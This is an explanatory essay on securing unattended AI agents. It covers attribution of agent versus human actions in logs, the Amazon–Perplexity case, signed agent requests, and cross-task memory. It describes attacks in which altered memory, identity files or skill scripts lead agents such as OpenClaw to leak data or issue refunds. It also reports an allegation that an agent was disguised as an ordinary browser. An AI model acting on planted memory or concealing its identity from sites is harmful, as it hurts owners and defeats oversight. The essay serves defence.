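Defenders of lasting access reply that constant sign-ins and prompts make people less careful. After two weeks, the manager will probably look for an "always allow" button or import all her cookies. In a test that Willison cites, most participants approved a clearly dangerous command. Typing a password every morning could also get her used to entering it whenever a form appears, which would make phishing easier.

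Many websites also don't offer logins with limited permissions. IMDA acknowledges that narrower access depends on each application, and that standards for giving agents restricted roles are still being developed. If the portal has only full accounts, an agent with three minutes of access could still order boxes.

The reply works better against daily sign-ins than against limited access. An agent that can only read prices doesn't need to ask before it acts, so limiting its access also removes the approval prompts. Willison accepts that an automatic check is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he still wants to find ways to run agents without data or tools that could cause harm.

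People can also break up the dangerous combination without ending every login. IMDA suggests using several agents with narrow jobs. The manager could have one agent for prices and another for email, each with its own profile, so the one that reads strangers' messages would have no access to the wholesaler. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, instead limits the network requests that could carry data out. OpenAI's security chief says users lose some functionality and the mode isn't meant for everyone.

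For the price check, a view-only account and a separate agent seem well worth an afternoon's setup, but entering a password every day doesn't seem worth the trouble. Signing in each time would be a reasonable precaution for the manager's bank account, where one bad run could lose more money than a year's supply of boxes costs.

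## Can records tell the agent's actions from the person's?

The login that the manager gives her agent also affects whether she can prove afterwards which of them acted, a problem known as attribution. If the agent has its own account at the wholesaler, the portal's records separate its visits from hers. If it uses her account, she needs other records to tell the visits apart.

Email makes attribution harder, because she and the agent may both write to suppliers from her mailbox. Suppose the wholesaler gets an email from her address ordering 5,000 boxes, which cost €2,190 at this week's price. She doesn't remember writing it, but it left the office computer at 14:03, when she was at her desk and the agent was running.

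### One email, five records

Someone trying to tell the agent's actions from the person's can look in five places. The agent transcript contains the model's messages and tool requests, and the host application's log lists the tools that ran, with their times and permissions. The operating system can log which programs started and under which user account, although Windows does this only if someone has switched it on. The browser history lists the pages opened in one browser profile. The mail service keeps its own log of sign-ins and messages.

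| Record | She sends it in her browser | The agent sends it in her browser | The agent sends it in its own browser | The agent sends it through a connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | Nothing | Requests to open the mailbox, type and click | The same requests | One request to a mail tool, with the recipient and text |
| Host application log | Nothing | Each browser action, with its time and permission | The same | One tool call, with its time and permission |
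| Operating-system log | Her browser, under her account | Her browser, under her account | A different program, under her account unless the agent has its own | The host application |
| Browser history | Her mailbox | Her mailbox | Nothing in her profile, but perhaps her mailbox in the agent's | Nothing |
| Mail service's log | Her account, the office's internet address, her browser | Her account, the office's internet address, her browser | Her account and the office's address, perhaps with a different browser or session | Her account, probably with the connector's name and a server's address |

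If the agent used her browser, the last three records look the same as if she had sent the email herself. Only the transcript and the host application's log differ, and both depend on the agent's own software.

An empty transcript is only good evidence that she sent the email herself if every agent run is recorded, which is hard to guarantee. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) warns that an employee can switch to a personal Claude account on the same computer, where the company's controls don't apply. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers block this on their networks, but not Team customers.

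Browser history is often weaker evidence than the table suggests. Many people open their webmail in the morning and leave it open all day, so the history may have an entry for 08:40 but none for 14:03.

Even with a full transcript, she has to match its times to the mail service's. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the documentation for its business customers, explains that all messages from one call to the model carry the time of that call. If the model requested the click on "Send" in a call at 14:02:58 and the result came back with the next call at 14:03:15, the click could have happened at any point in those 17 seconds. A host application log that records when the tool finished and how long it ran might narrow this to two seconds, if the office computer's clock agrees with the mail service's. The narrower window matters if she was sending other emails at the time.

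### Why the mail service records the same account

When the manager clicks "Send" in webmail, the browser sends the message with her cookie, so the mail service logs it under her account. If an agent clicks "Send" in her browser, the service receives the same request and logs it the same way.

The other details in the log do little to show whether the agent or the person acted. Computers in an office usually share one internet address, so the address may not even identify the machine. The browser also reports its name and version, but these can be false, and the agent may be using the same browser as the person.

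The mail service may be able to tell the agent's session from the manager's if she signed in separately in the agent's browser, but it can't tell them apart by their cookies if she imported hers.

A connector usually leaves the clearest trace. The manager authorised it as a named application, and the mail service can log that name beside her account. According to Harmonic, Claude's connector calls run from servers, so an email sent this way doesn't leave from the office computer, and the log would probably contain a server's address instead of the office's.

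### How computer use blurs the operating-system log

An operating-system log records which program was used and under which user account, but not whether a person or software acting for them was using it. This is enough to identify the agent's actions when it has its own browser, because that browser appears in the log as a separate program. With computer use, the host application moves the pointer and presses keys in the manager's own mail program, so the log shows the same program and account as when she uses it herself.

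Windows marks artificial clicks and keystrokes so that programs can check for them, but its ordinary logs don't list individual clicks. Knowing that the host application was open at the time of a click doesn't show whether the agent made it, because on an always-on machine the application is always open. A separate Windows account for the agent would make its programs identifiable, as long as the agent worked on its own desktop and not on the person's.

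### What Claude Cowork now records

In March 2026 companies had no central transcript of what Claude Cowork did on their employees' computers. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a customer's security staff use to retrieve records of Claude use. Conversation histories stayed on each employee's machine, where administrators couldn't export them. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

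This changed with a new interface that Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates to 11 August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced it as a beta for Enterprise customers. The beta covered prompts, responses, the content of tool calls, and text from skills and from documents that Claude creates. Each record also contained a verified user ID, an email address and timestamps. The beta left out Claude Code when used on the web, through Anthropic's developer platform, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

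Harmonic reports that the Cowork coverage left beta on 26 August. In September, Anthropic's list of events in the separate audit log included sign-ins, new chats and uploaded files, but still no Cowork actions.

For sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic's servers create the transcript from the requests that reach the model. The employer doesn't need to install anything, but it gets only what the host application sent. The documentation warns that these transcripts cover only Claude's instructions and output, "not what occurred on the device".

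File actions therefore appear only as tool calls and their results. If Claude reads the orders spreadsheet with a tool, the transcript contains the file's name and the returned text, cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the investigator asks for more. If Claude runs a script that renames 200 files, the transcript should contain the script and its printed output, but not a separate entry for each renamed file.

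Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention screen clicks, but they are also tool calls, so a click on "Send" should appear in the transcript as a request with a position on the screen. The transcript replaces every image with a placeholder, however, so an investigator may learn where the agent clicked but not what it clicked on. This is barely a problem yet for full computer use, because only Enterprise customers can retrieve these transcripts and, according to Harmonic, only individual customers had full computer use in mid-September. Clicks in a browser could raise the same problem.

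The label "user" in a transcript doesn't always mean that a person typed the text. Tool results also carry this label, as do a project's instruction files and skills, which look like ordinary messages. If a transcript contains a "user" message to order boxes whenever the price drops, a manager may have typed it that day, or it may have been in an instruction file for months.

Records of cloud sessions show more clearly than local ones who started the work. When a scheduled Cowork task runs in the cloud, its record lists an agent as the session's owner and the person who started it in a separate field. Records of sessions on the user's machine have only a field for the user, so a local task that started by itself would presumably look like a session the user started. Neither record includes the task's name or schedule. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says the transcripts omit Claude Code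 routines that run in the cloud.

Cloud transcripts are also easier to lose. If an employee deletes a cloud session, the company can no longer retrieve its transcript, so the company has to export anything it may need as evidence beforehand. Nobody can delete a local session's transcript through the Compliance API, and Anthropic keeps it for six years by default.

### Who approved the email

Cowork can also send a host application log to the customer through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting logs from software. This feature was already available in March, and both Team and Enterprise plans include it. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the log's fields, of which the most useful for attribution is the source of each permission: a one-time approval by the user, a lasting approval by the user, or the settings. The manager could use this field to find out whether someone approved the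 email at 14:03 or a standing permission from the spring covered it. If other people use her computer, the log can't show who clicked "approve".

Another field links every action to the prompt that triggered it. If the agent sent the email while working on a request to sort invoices, the manager has good reason to suspect prompt injection or a mistake.

| | Compliance API transcript | OpenTelemetry log |
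|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Yes | Only if an administrator turns them on |
| Local files | Names and text that passed through a tool | Connected folders, plus file paths if an administrator turns them on |
| Permission for each action | No separate field | Yes, with its source |
| Computer | Not identified | An identifier for the installation |
| Who holds it | Anthropic | The customer |

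Cowork sends no events to the customer's log until an administrator sets an address for them. If the company's network rules don't allow that address, the events are lost without a warning. A log with no entry for a given time may therefore mean only that nobody set up the logging properly.

Hyrax rightly objects that activity logs can't confirm that someone properly granted the agent its access. The permission field shows why the host application let the agent send this email, but not whether the manager should have connected her mailbox or whether her employer allowed it.

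### The right session, the wrong computer

An accurate record can still mislead. For example, one user of Hermes Agent, the local program from Nous Research, was at a Windows computer connected to Hermes on a Mac and asked the agent to use "my browser". The agent opened Chrome on the Mac, but the user's signed-in Chrome was on the Windows machine.

The user reported this on GitHub, and Foma (2026), in *The session stored desktop*, traced the cause in the program's code. Foma is an AI agent with a blog, and it read the code without running a remote session. By its account, Hermes records the session's source as "desktop" because that describes the program on the Mac. Someone sitting at the Mac would produce the same entry. When Hermes describes the computer to the model, it also describes the Mac. Hermes records the login of the person who connects, but not which machine they are using.

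The code is public, so others can check this reading, though a live test would be better evidence. The issue was still open on 14 September and marked low priority.

The bakery's manager could run into the same problem. If she had been at home at 14:03, connected to an agent at the office, a session record like this one would name the office computer, and the mail service would log the office's internet address. Both records would show only where the agent was running, but a colleague might take them as independent proof that she was at her desk. Hermes could prevent this confusion by storing identifiers for both the machine she was using and the one running the agent.

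### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's operator has only the last of the five records. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in the Comet browser, partly because of what that record contained. According to NDTV's *Amazon Loses US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* adds the claim that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. If so, the agent's orders would look much like the customer's in Amazon's log.

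Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to stop people from using an assistant they chose because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Both companies have money at stake, so their motives do little to show which is right.

In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the appeals court suspended the order a week later. It threw the order out on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the August ruling the first decision by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the US computer-fraud law, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

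The Ninth Circuit looked closely at where Perplexity's assistant runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon would probably lose its claim under the CFAA.

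For legal purposes, the court could treat the customer as the one who accessed Amazon even if the agent made every click. A shop therefore can't use the decision to show that a customer personally placed an order, and the wholesaler can't use it to show that the manager wrote the email.

The decision may also help cloud agents less. Cooley notes that the court contrasted Comet with *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the defendant's own systems caused messages to go directly to Facebook. An agent such as Muse opens websites from its provider's servers, which seems closer to that case. The judges didn't decide this, and Retail Insight Network reports that they limited the ruling to the facts in front of them.

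On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where Amazon can still argue the rest of its case.

Amazon wants to know when an agent is shopping, and that seems reasonable whatever one thinks of its wish to keep agents out. A shop should handle an order that an agent placed by mistake differently from one placed with a stolen password. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which Perplexity has reason to fear. Unless shops promise not to turn away agents that identify themselves, developers have little reason to disclose them.

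### Signed requests and agent identities

Cloudflare and others are developing a method called Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests to websites. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. The signature covers details such as the site's address and an expiry time. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so a valid signature is much stronger evidence of where a request came from than the name a browser reports for itself.

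Signed requests would change only one of the five records, the mail service's log. They suit an agent with its own browser, especially in the cloud, where the provider can protect the key. If the agent used the manager's everyday browser, the software would have to sign the agent's clicks and leave hers unsigned, even in the same mailbox. The key would also be on her computer, where other programs might copy it. A missing signature wouldn't prove that a person acted, because a developer who wants to hide an agent can leave its requests unsigned.

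A signature from the provider also doesn't identify the customer who gave the instruction. For connectors, an existing extension to OAuth (the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons) can put both the agent's and the person's identities in one token. The mail service could then log that an agent sent the email on the manager's behalf. This too would change only the mail service's log, but that log contains the entry that currently causes the most confusion.

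In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. It asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to a person. The paper was a proposal for a project, not a standard that mail services could adopt. If the project leads to a common agent identifier, the mail service and the host application could both log it, and an investigator could match the two records.

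If the agent has a separate account, the connected service's own log can show that the agent acted, without waiting for a standard. Harmonic reports that Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, works through service accounts that the customer sets up. If the bakery's agent wrote from orders@ and the manager from her own address, the sender's address would show who ordered the boxes, and nobody would need to check five records. This only works if the agent can't open her mailbox and she doesn't use orders@.

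### The privacy objection to fuller logs

Fuller logs make it easier to tell the agent's actions from a person's because they contain more of what people did and wrote. Anthropic warns that its transcripts don't mask passwords or personal data. A record that shows who ordered some boxes may therefore also hold a supplier's bank details or an employee's sick note for six years.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists drafted emails among the data available from its Outlook add-in, so the records may include emails that nobody sent. If an employee asks Claude for an angry reply and then decides not to send it, the draft is still available to the employer. The same page lists more than 50 companies whose products can take in Claude data, including several that look for risky behaviour by employees. Each product a customer connects is another place the data could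 leak from.

*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same tension in personal assistants. It points out that automatically collected traces such as messages and screen activity can reveal more than people mean to share, and that continuous recording also captures bystanders. In the bakery example, the bystanders include the wholesaler's staff, who never agreed to have their emails stored in the bakery's agent logs.

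Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this objection. It says an earlier version of its monitoring page stated that OpenTelemetry events always included prompts and tool details. Current versions of Claude Desktop leave them out by default. However, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* notes that email addresses and the paths of connected folders still go to the customer's log. A folder name such as "Divorce" can reveal private information.

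Leaving out the details makes the log less useful because it removes the names of connector tools as well as the content. The entry for 14:03 might then show that some connector ran successfully, but not that it sent an email.

Records of the agent can only rule out that the agent sent the email. Proving that the manager clicked "Send" would require recording her keystrokes or screen, and the company would then be monitoring its staff all day to settle an occasional dispute about an agent. It seems better to keep complete records of the agent and record as little as possible about the person, even though this leaves some cases unresolved.

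Matching the agent's record of an email to the mail service's log takes very little data. Every message normally carries an ID. If the connector returned that ID and the host application stored it with the time and the source of the permission, the manager could match the two records even if the application kept none of the email's text. This wouldn't work for an agent that clicks "Send" in the manager's own browser, because webmail doesn't usually display the ID when it sends a message.

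## Does harm pass from one task to the next?

Even a complete record of the run that sent the email might not show why the agent sent it, because the cause could be a note the agent saved days earlier. Login state also carries over between tasks, but it only determines which accounts the agent can open, while cross-task memory can change what the agent does in them.

### The files an agent reads before it starts

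OpenClaw is a useful example because its owner can read its memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the program keeps memory as plain text files in a folder, and the model has no other memory. The folder also holds the agent's rules and skills, as OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes. A session here is one conversation or one scheduled run.

| File or folder | What it holds | When the model receives it |
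|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Rules for how the agent should work | At the start of every session |
| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | The agent's character, tone, limits and name | At the start of every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | At the start of every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start of private sessions, but not in group chats |
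| Daily notes | Observations, in one file per day | Today's and yesterday's when the owner starts a new conversation, older ones when a search finds them |
| Skills | Instructions and scripts for particular jobs | When the agent uses the skill |

The owner can edit any of these files. The agent can change them too, and its standard instructions encourage it to write down lasting facts as it works. Two automatic processes also add to memory. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation to fit the context window, it gives the model an extra turn, which the user doesn't see, to save anything important to that day's notes. A scheduled process called dreaming later copies the strongest notes into MEMORY.md. Dreaming now runs unless the owner turns it off, though an older version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* described it as off by default.

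Dreaming chooses notes for MEMORY.md partly by how often the agent has recalled them and for how many different queries. These counts are a reasonable test of whether a note is useful, but they don't show whether it is true. A wrong note that several tasks rely on may be more likely to reach MEMORY.md than a correct one that only one task needs.

### A wrong note and three transcripts

Suppose that on Monday, as a special offer, the wholesaler's portal lists boxes in packs of 500 at €219 instead of the usual packs of 1,000 at €438. The agent compares the prices correctly, then saves a note to double the portal's price because the wholesaler quotes per 500 boxes. It doesn't record that the offer is temporary.

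By Wednesday the offer is over and the portal again lists a thousand boxes at €438. While updating the bakery's cost spreadsheet, the agent follows its note and enters €876. On Friday the manager asks for a quote for 300 boxed lunches. The agent takes the cost from the spreadsheet and charges the customer €262.80 for boxes instead of €131.40.

Friday's transcript contains no obvious mistake. The agent opened the right spreadsheet and multiplied correctly, and a monitor following its sequence of actions would find nothing odd. A reviewer who goes back to Wednesday finds the agent applying a rule from its memory, which looks like proper behaviour. Only Monday's transcript shows where the rule came from, and the offer that would explain it is no longer on the portal. The log field that links each action to a prompt leads only to the manager's ordinary request on Friday.

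Partial repairs don't last. If the manager corrects the quote, the spreadsheet still contains €876, and if she corrects the spreadsheet, the agent will double the price again at the next update.

A stranger could start the same chain with a planted notice. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt can't repair a false memory. The workstation's location makes little difference. An agent that gets a fresh browser profile for each task will still double the price if it keeps its notes, and a mistake in one of Duet's channels can reach the others because they share a memory. The owner of a local agent can search the files for the word "double", though.

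### Tests on a live agent

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how much altered files change what OpenClaw does. They divided its persistent state into capability (the skills), identity (the agent's character, its rules and the owner's profile) and knowledge (the facts in memory).

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with live connections to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe, which they kept in test mode so that no money moved. Six of their 12 scenarios were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan or medical notes. The other six were actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting email. They tested each scenario with the agent's state unaltered and again after altering one part of it. This made 88 cases for each of four models, and they ran every case five times. An attack counted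 as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| Harmful actions carried out (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State unaltered | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Knowledge altered | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity altered | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 64.3 |
| Capability altered | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 68.3 |

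Altering one part of the agent's state raised the average rate of harmful actions from about a quarter of cases to around two thirds or more. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still more than tripled. The agent also took harmful actions fairly often with its state unaltered, so memory isn't the only problem.

Half of the knowledge tests planted the false fact in the same conversation as the harmful action, so they don't show that harm carries over to another task. The other half used long-term memory, and their average works out at about 79 per cent from the study's figures. In those tests, three of the four models saved at least 98 per cent of the false facts, and Opus 4.6 saved 75 per cent.

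Skills pose a separate problem because they can contain scripts, which OpenClaw runs without first showing them to the model. Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's text in only 3.3 per cent of cases, but attacks placed in the script succeeded every time. A more careful model helps only if it reads the script first, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did before refusing.

The study begins after an attacker has got a message to the agent or a skill onto the machine, so its percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary owner is to be harmed. It also covers only one program, in scenarios the researchers wrote by hand, and newer models may resist attacks better. But it is strong evidence that altered state can cause harm in a later session when the agent is connected to real services.

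### Who decides what to remember

The software can save a wrong note without an attacker's involvement, because it selects most of what it saves. The best measurements come from ChatGPT. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries in the chat histories of 80 users. They searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found such a request before 84 entries, or 4 per cent. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without one.

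The 96 per cent figure shows that users rarely decided to save a particular fact. It doesn't show that ChatGPT saved those entries without authorisation. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request, and users can review and delete them. A keyword search can also miss requests phrased differently.

Dash and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the memory entries came directly from what the user had said. The other 16 per cent, roughly 330 entries, aren't necessarily false, but a user would have to read through the list to find any that are. About 35 per cent of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's rules said ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive data unless the user asked. The 35 per cent figure is rough, because GPT-4o sorted the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

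Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT saved over 95 per cent of memory entries without an explicit request, even though the search for such requests covered four languages and allowed for misspellings. It also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. Someone who asks about a week of bad sleep might be treated as an insomniac in every later conversation, much as the bakery's agent turned a special offer into a permanent rule.

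Both samples come from ChatGPT's older memory system. OpenAI has since introduced one that builds up memory in the background, a process it also calls dreaming. The exact percentages may have changed, but a background process seems unlikely to give users more control over each entry.

### True notes in the wrong task

Accurate notes can also do harm if the agent retrieves them for a task where they don't belong. An agent with hundreds of notes can't give the model all of them, so it searches for those that resemble the current request. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The usual measure of resemblance between a request's list, q, and a note's list, m, is their cosine similarity, (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent adds the highest-scoring notes to the prompt. A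 high-scoring note is on a similar subject but may still be inappropriate to use.

Suppose the manager once mentioned to her agent that one of her bakers was off work with depression. Months later, she asks it to write to the wholesaler and explain that staff absence has delayed a payment. The note about the baker may well score highly for relevance, but the wholesaler should not learn what it says.

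Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested how often this happens with true memories and no attacker. In 200 tests on OpenClaw, graded by GPT-4o-mini, a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life influenced the answer 2 per cent of the time with GPT-5.1, 25 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.5 per cent with Qwen-3-8B, a small model. The tests deliberately looked for this failure, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

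Harmless facts about a user's personality also affected how the agent used its tools. In another 105 tests, memories of traits such as impatience changed settings that determine whether an agent asks for approval, keeps a log or can undo a change. Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 39 per cent without memory and 61 per cent with OpenClaw's memory. The paper's introduction gives 5.1 per cent without memory, but its detailed results don't support that figure. An owner who checks the notes for anything suspicious would probably keep one that says "prefers quick results".

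Zhang and colleagues propose a small filter, MemGate, which adjusts each note's score according to the task before the agent chooses which notes to use. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, it cut leaks between unrelated subjects from 27 to 3.5 per cent, and the agent did slightly better on a standard test of long-term memory. These results look promising, but they come from the filter's developers. The filter also wouldn't necessarily stop the note about doubling the price, because that note is about the task.

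### How many runs one note can reach

The risk of saving a harmful note adds up over many runs, just as the risk from planted instructions does. In an invented example, an agent runs every hour for 30 days, or 720 times, and each run has a 0.1 per cent chance of saving such a note. The chance that at least one run saves a harmful note is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51 per cent.

Reviewing the notes afterwards doesn't change that chance, but it limits how many runs a harmful note can affect. The table assumes that every later run reads the note, that a review always finds and deletes it, and that the agent is equally likely to save it on any run in the 30 days.

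| When someone reviews the notes | Later runs affected by one harmful note, on average | At most |
|---|---|---|
| After the last run of each day | 11.5 | 23 |
| After the last run of the month | 359.5 | 719 |
| Never, counting to the end of the first year | About 8,400 | 8,759 |

Reviewing notes daily instead of monthly reduces a note's average reach by a factor of about 31. During the month, monthly review is no better than no review. OpenClaw normally stops auto-loading daily notes after two days, so the longest reach applies mainly to notes that get into MEMORY.md.

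The 51 per cent figure also depends on the runs being independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another. They probably aren't, because if a misleading notice is on the portal all day, that day's 24 runs may all save it or all ignore it. If each day's runs always had the same outcome, the chance of any harmful note in the month would fall to about 3 per cent, but any day that produced one would produce 24. A harmful note could also lead the agent to write others, raising the later risk. OpenClaw prevents the simplest version of this by marking text recalled from memory so that it doesn't save the text again as a new fact.

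### Labels, approval, expiry and rollback

One remedy is to record where each note came from. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes labels for four kinds of material: what the owner typed, what the agent derived from the owner's words, what came from outside sources such as web pages, and what the system generated. The model can't change a label by writing text. Dreaming copies only the first two kinds into MEMORY.md. If OpenClaw's records mark the whole file as untrusted, the program leaves it out of the prompt and logs a warning.

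These labels should prevent dreaming from turning a planted notice into a lasting rule. They should also stop the note about doubling the price, because it came from the portal. But last week's price also came from the portal, and the agent needs it for the comparison. Labels also can't catch a mistake in a note that the agent derived from the manager's own words. OpenClaw acknowledges that its checks don't protect against every attack on memory.

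Labels are also an imperfect way to trace a fault. When OpenClaw excludes a file, its diagnostic command shows the session that last made a recorded change. That session may be later than the one that caused the problem, so the owner could end up reading the wrong transcript.

Another option is to require approval before the agent saves anything. Wang and colleagues instructed OpenClaw to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average, the share of harmful changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent. The share of legitimate changes that got through fell from 100 per cent to 13.2 per cent or less, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that current models can't reliably tell harmful changes from legitimate ones. However, an agent that stops to ask leaves the file unchanged in both cases, and it can still save a legitimate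 change if the owner approves. The result may partly show what happens when nobody answers, which is normal when an agent works at night.

Approving entries also takes attention. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved an entry about once every 11 user messages, and few people would read that many approval prompts carefully. The manager might have approved the doubling note anyway, since it was correct on Monday.

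An expiry date would have worked better for that note. If it had lapsed on Tuesday, the agent would have entered the right price on Wednesday. In the invented example, with a seven-day limit, a note could affect at most 168 later runs, even if nobody reviewed it. OpenClaw recommends that a note affecting later actions include when it applies, when it expires and who is responsible for it. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy". The model may overlook an expiry date written in a note, so the host application has to remove the note when it expires. Someone also has to choose sensible dates, because the bakery needs to remember a regular customer's nut allergy long after it can forget a one-day offer.

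After harm has happened, rollback can return memory to an earlier state. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in Git, which stores successive versions of files. The manager could restore Sunday's version if someone had saved one, but she would also lose the week's correct notes.

OpenClaw now has a more selective command that removes tracked notes by the session they came from and keeps the program from adding them again. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on 25 August, described its built-in memory as not yet able to do this. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* states that the command doesn't erase everything the agent has seen or written. OpenClaw also notes that the original conversation and any copies outside the program remain.

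At the bakery, the command might remove Monday's note, but it wouldn't correct the €876 in the spreadsheet or take back a quote the customer has already received. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, describe the same problem with private facts. Deleting the source leaves the summaries and skills an agent derived from it, and the agent may still store information it no longer uses. In their survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability. Developers have put far more work into helping agents accumulate and find information than into helping them recover from bad information.

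### Memory also carries corrections

Having the agent forget everything after each task would be simpler, but defenders of memory reply that it would also forget its owner's corrections. If the manager has told it never to mention staff illness to suppliers, she doesn't want to repeat the instruction before every email, and she isn't there at eight in the morning to do so.

The defences that Wang and colleagues tried support this reply. The researchers added safety material to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates after alteration, and repeated the tests.

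| Harmful actions carried out (%) | State unaltered | Knowledge altered | Identity altered | Capability altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Safety principles in the rules file | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| A skill with a checklist before each action | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

Giving the agent simple facts, such as that nobody can reverse a refund, prevented more than half of the harm from altered knowledge. The checklist worked better, but only if the agent loaded it at the start of the session. Installing it and leaving the agent to use it had little effect. None of the three defences did much against harmful skills, whose scripts run without the model evaluating them. Running skills in a sandbox and checking who wrote them would be more useful against that kind of harm.

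Deciding what to keep remains difficult. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found, using 20 simulated users, that a memory of limited size kept substantially more of the important information if it skipped one-off conversations. This worked well when the system was told exactly which conversations to skip, but methods that had to identify them brought only small gains. Real users' conversations are presumably less tidy than simulated ones.

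But the manager can keep her corrections separate from the agent's own notes. Lasting rules can go in a file that the agent can read but not change, provided the agent doesn't run under an account that can lift the restriction. Prices can go in a table with their dates and pack sizes. The host application's permissions should enforce any rules that must always hold. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory as context rather than enforced configuration, and recommends a separate check for actions that the owner wants to block whatever Claude decides.

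The agent's remaining notes could then expire after a few days unless the manager chose to keep them. Her rule about staff illness would stay, and the note about doubling the price would disappear without anyone having to find it. She would still need to check the spreadsheet, because if the note expired on Thursday, the agent would already have entered the wrong price there on Wednesday.

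## Can anyone check or stop an agent that works unattended?

Expiring notes and logins with restricted access limit the damage from a bad run, but someone still has to notice and stop it. When the bakery's agent starts at eight, the manager may be serving customers. She can decide beforehand which actions need her approval, or let an automatic check decide for her. If both fail, she needs a way to stop the agent.

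### What Duet and Muse have to ask about

Claude Duet has to ask before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information, according to Anthropic's account in Help Net Security. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* adds signing documents and says the rule covers messages in general, so it isn't clear whether a routine email to the wholesaler needs approval. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, so the manager can't approve next month's boxes in advance. Scheduled work follows the same rules.

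Duet must refuse to get into someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with approval. Anthropic also instructs it never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers, even if the user asks. Duet needs explicit consent to share health or financial details, but an instruction to send them can count as consent. If the manager tells Duet to email the payroll to her accountant, she has presumably consented to sharing every salary in it.

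Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Meta (2026). Meta's launch announcement doesn't list any actions that Muse refuses even when the user approves them. But users choose what Muse can do in each connected app, so the manager could let it read her mail without letting it send any. This protects her better than an approval prompt, because she can't approve the wrong email in a hurry if Muse can't send email.

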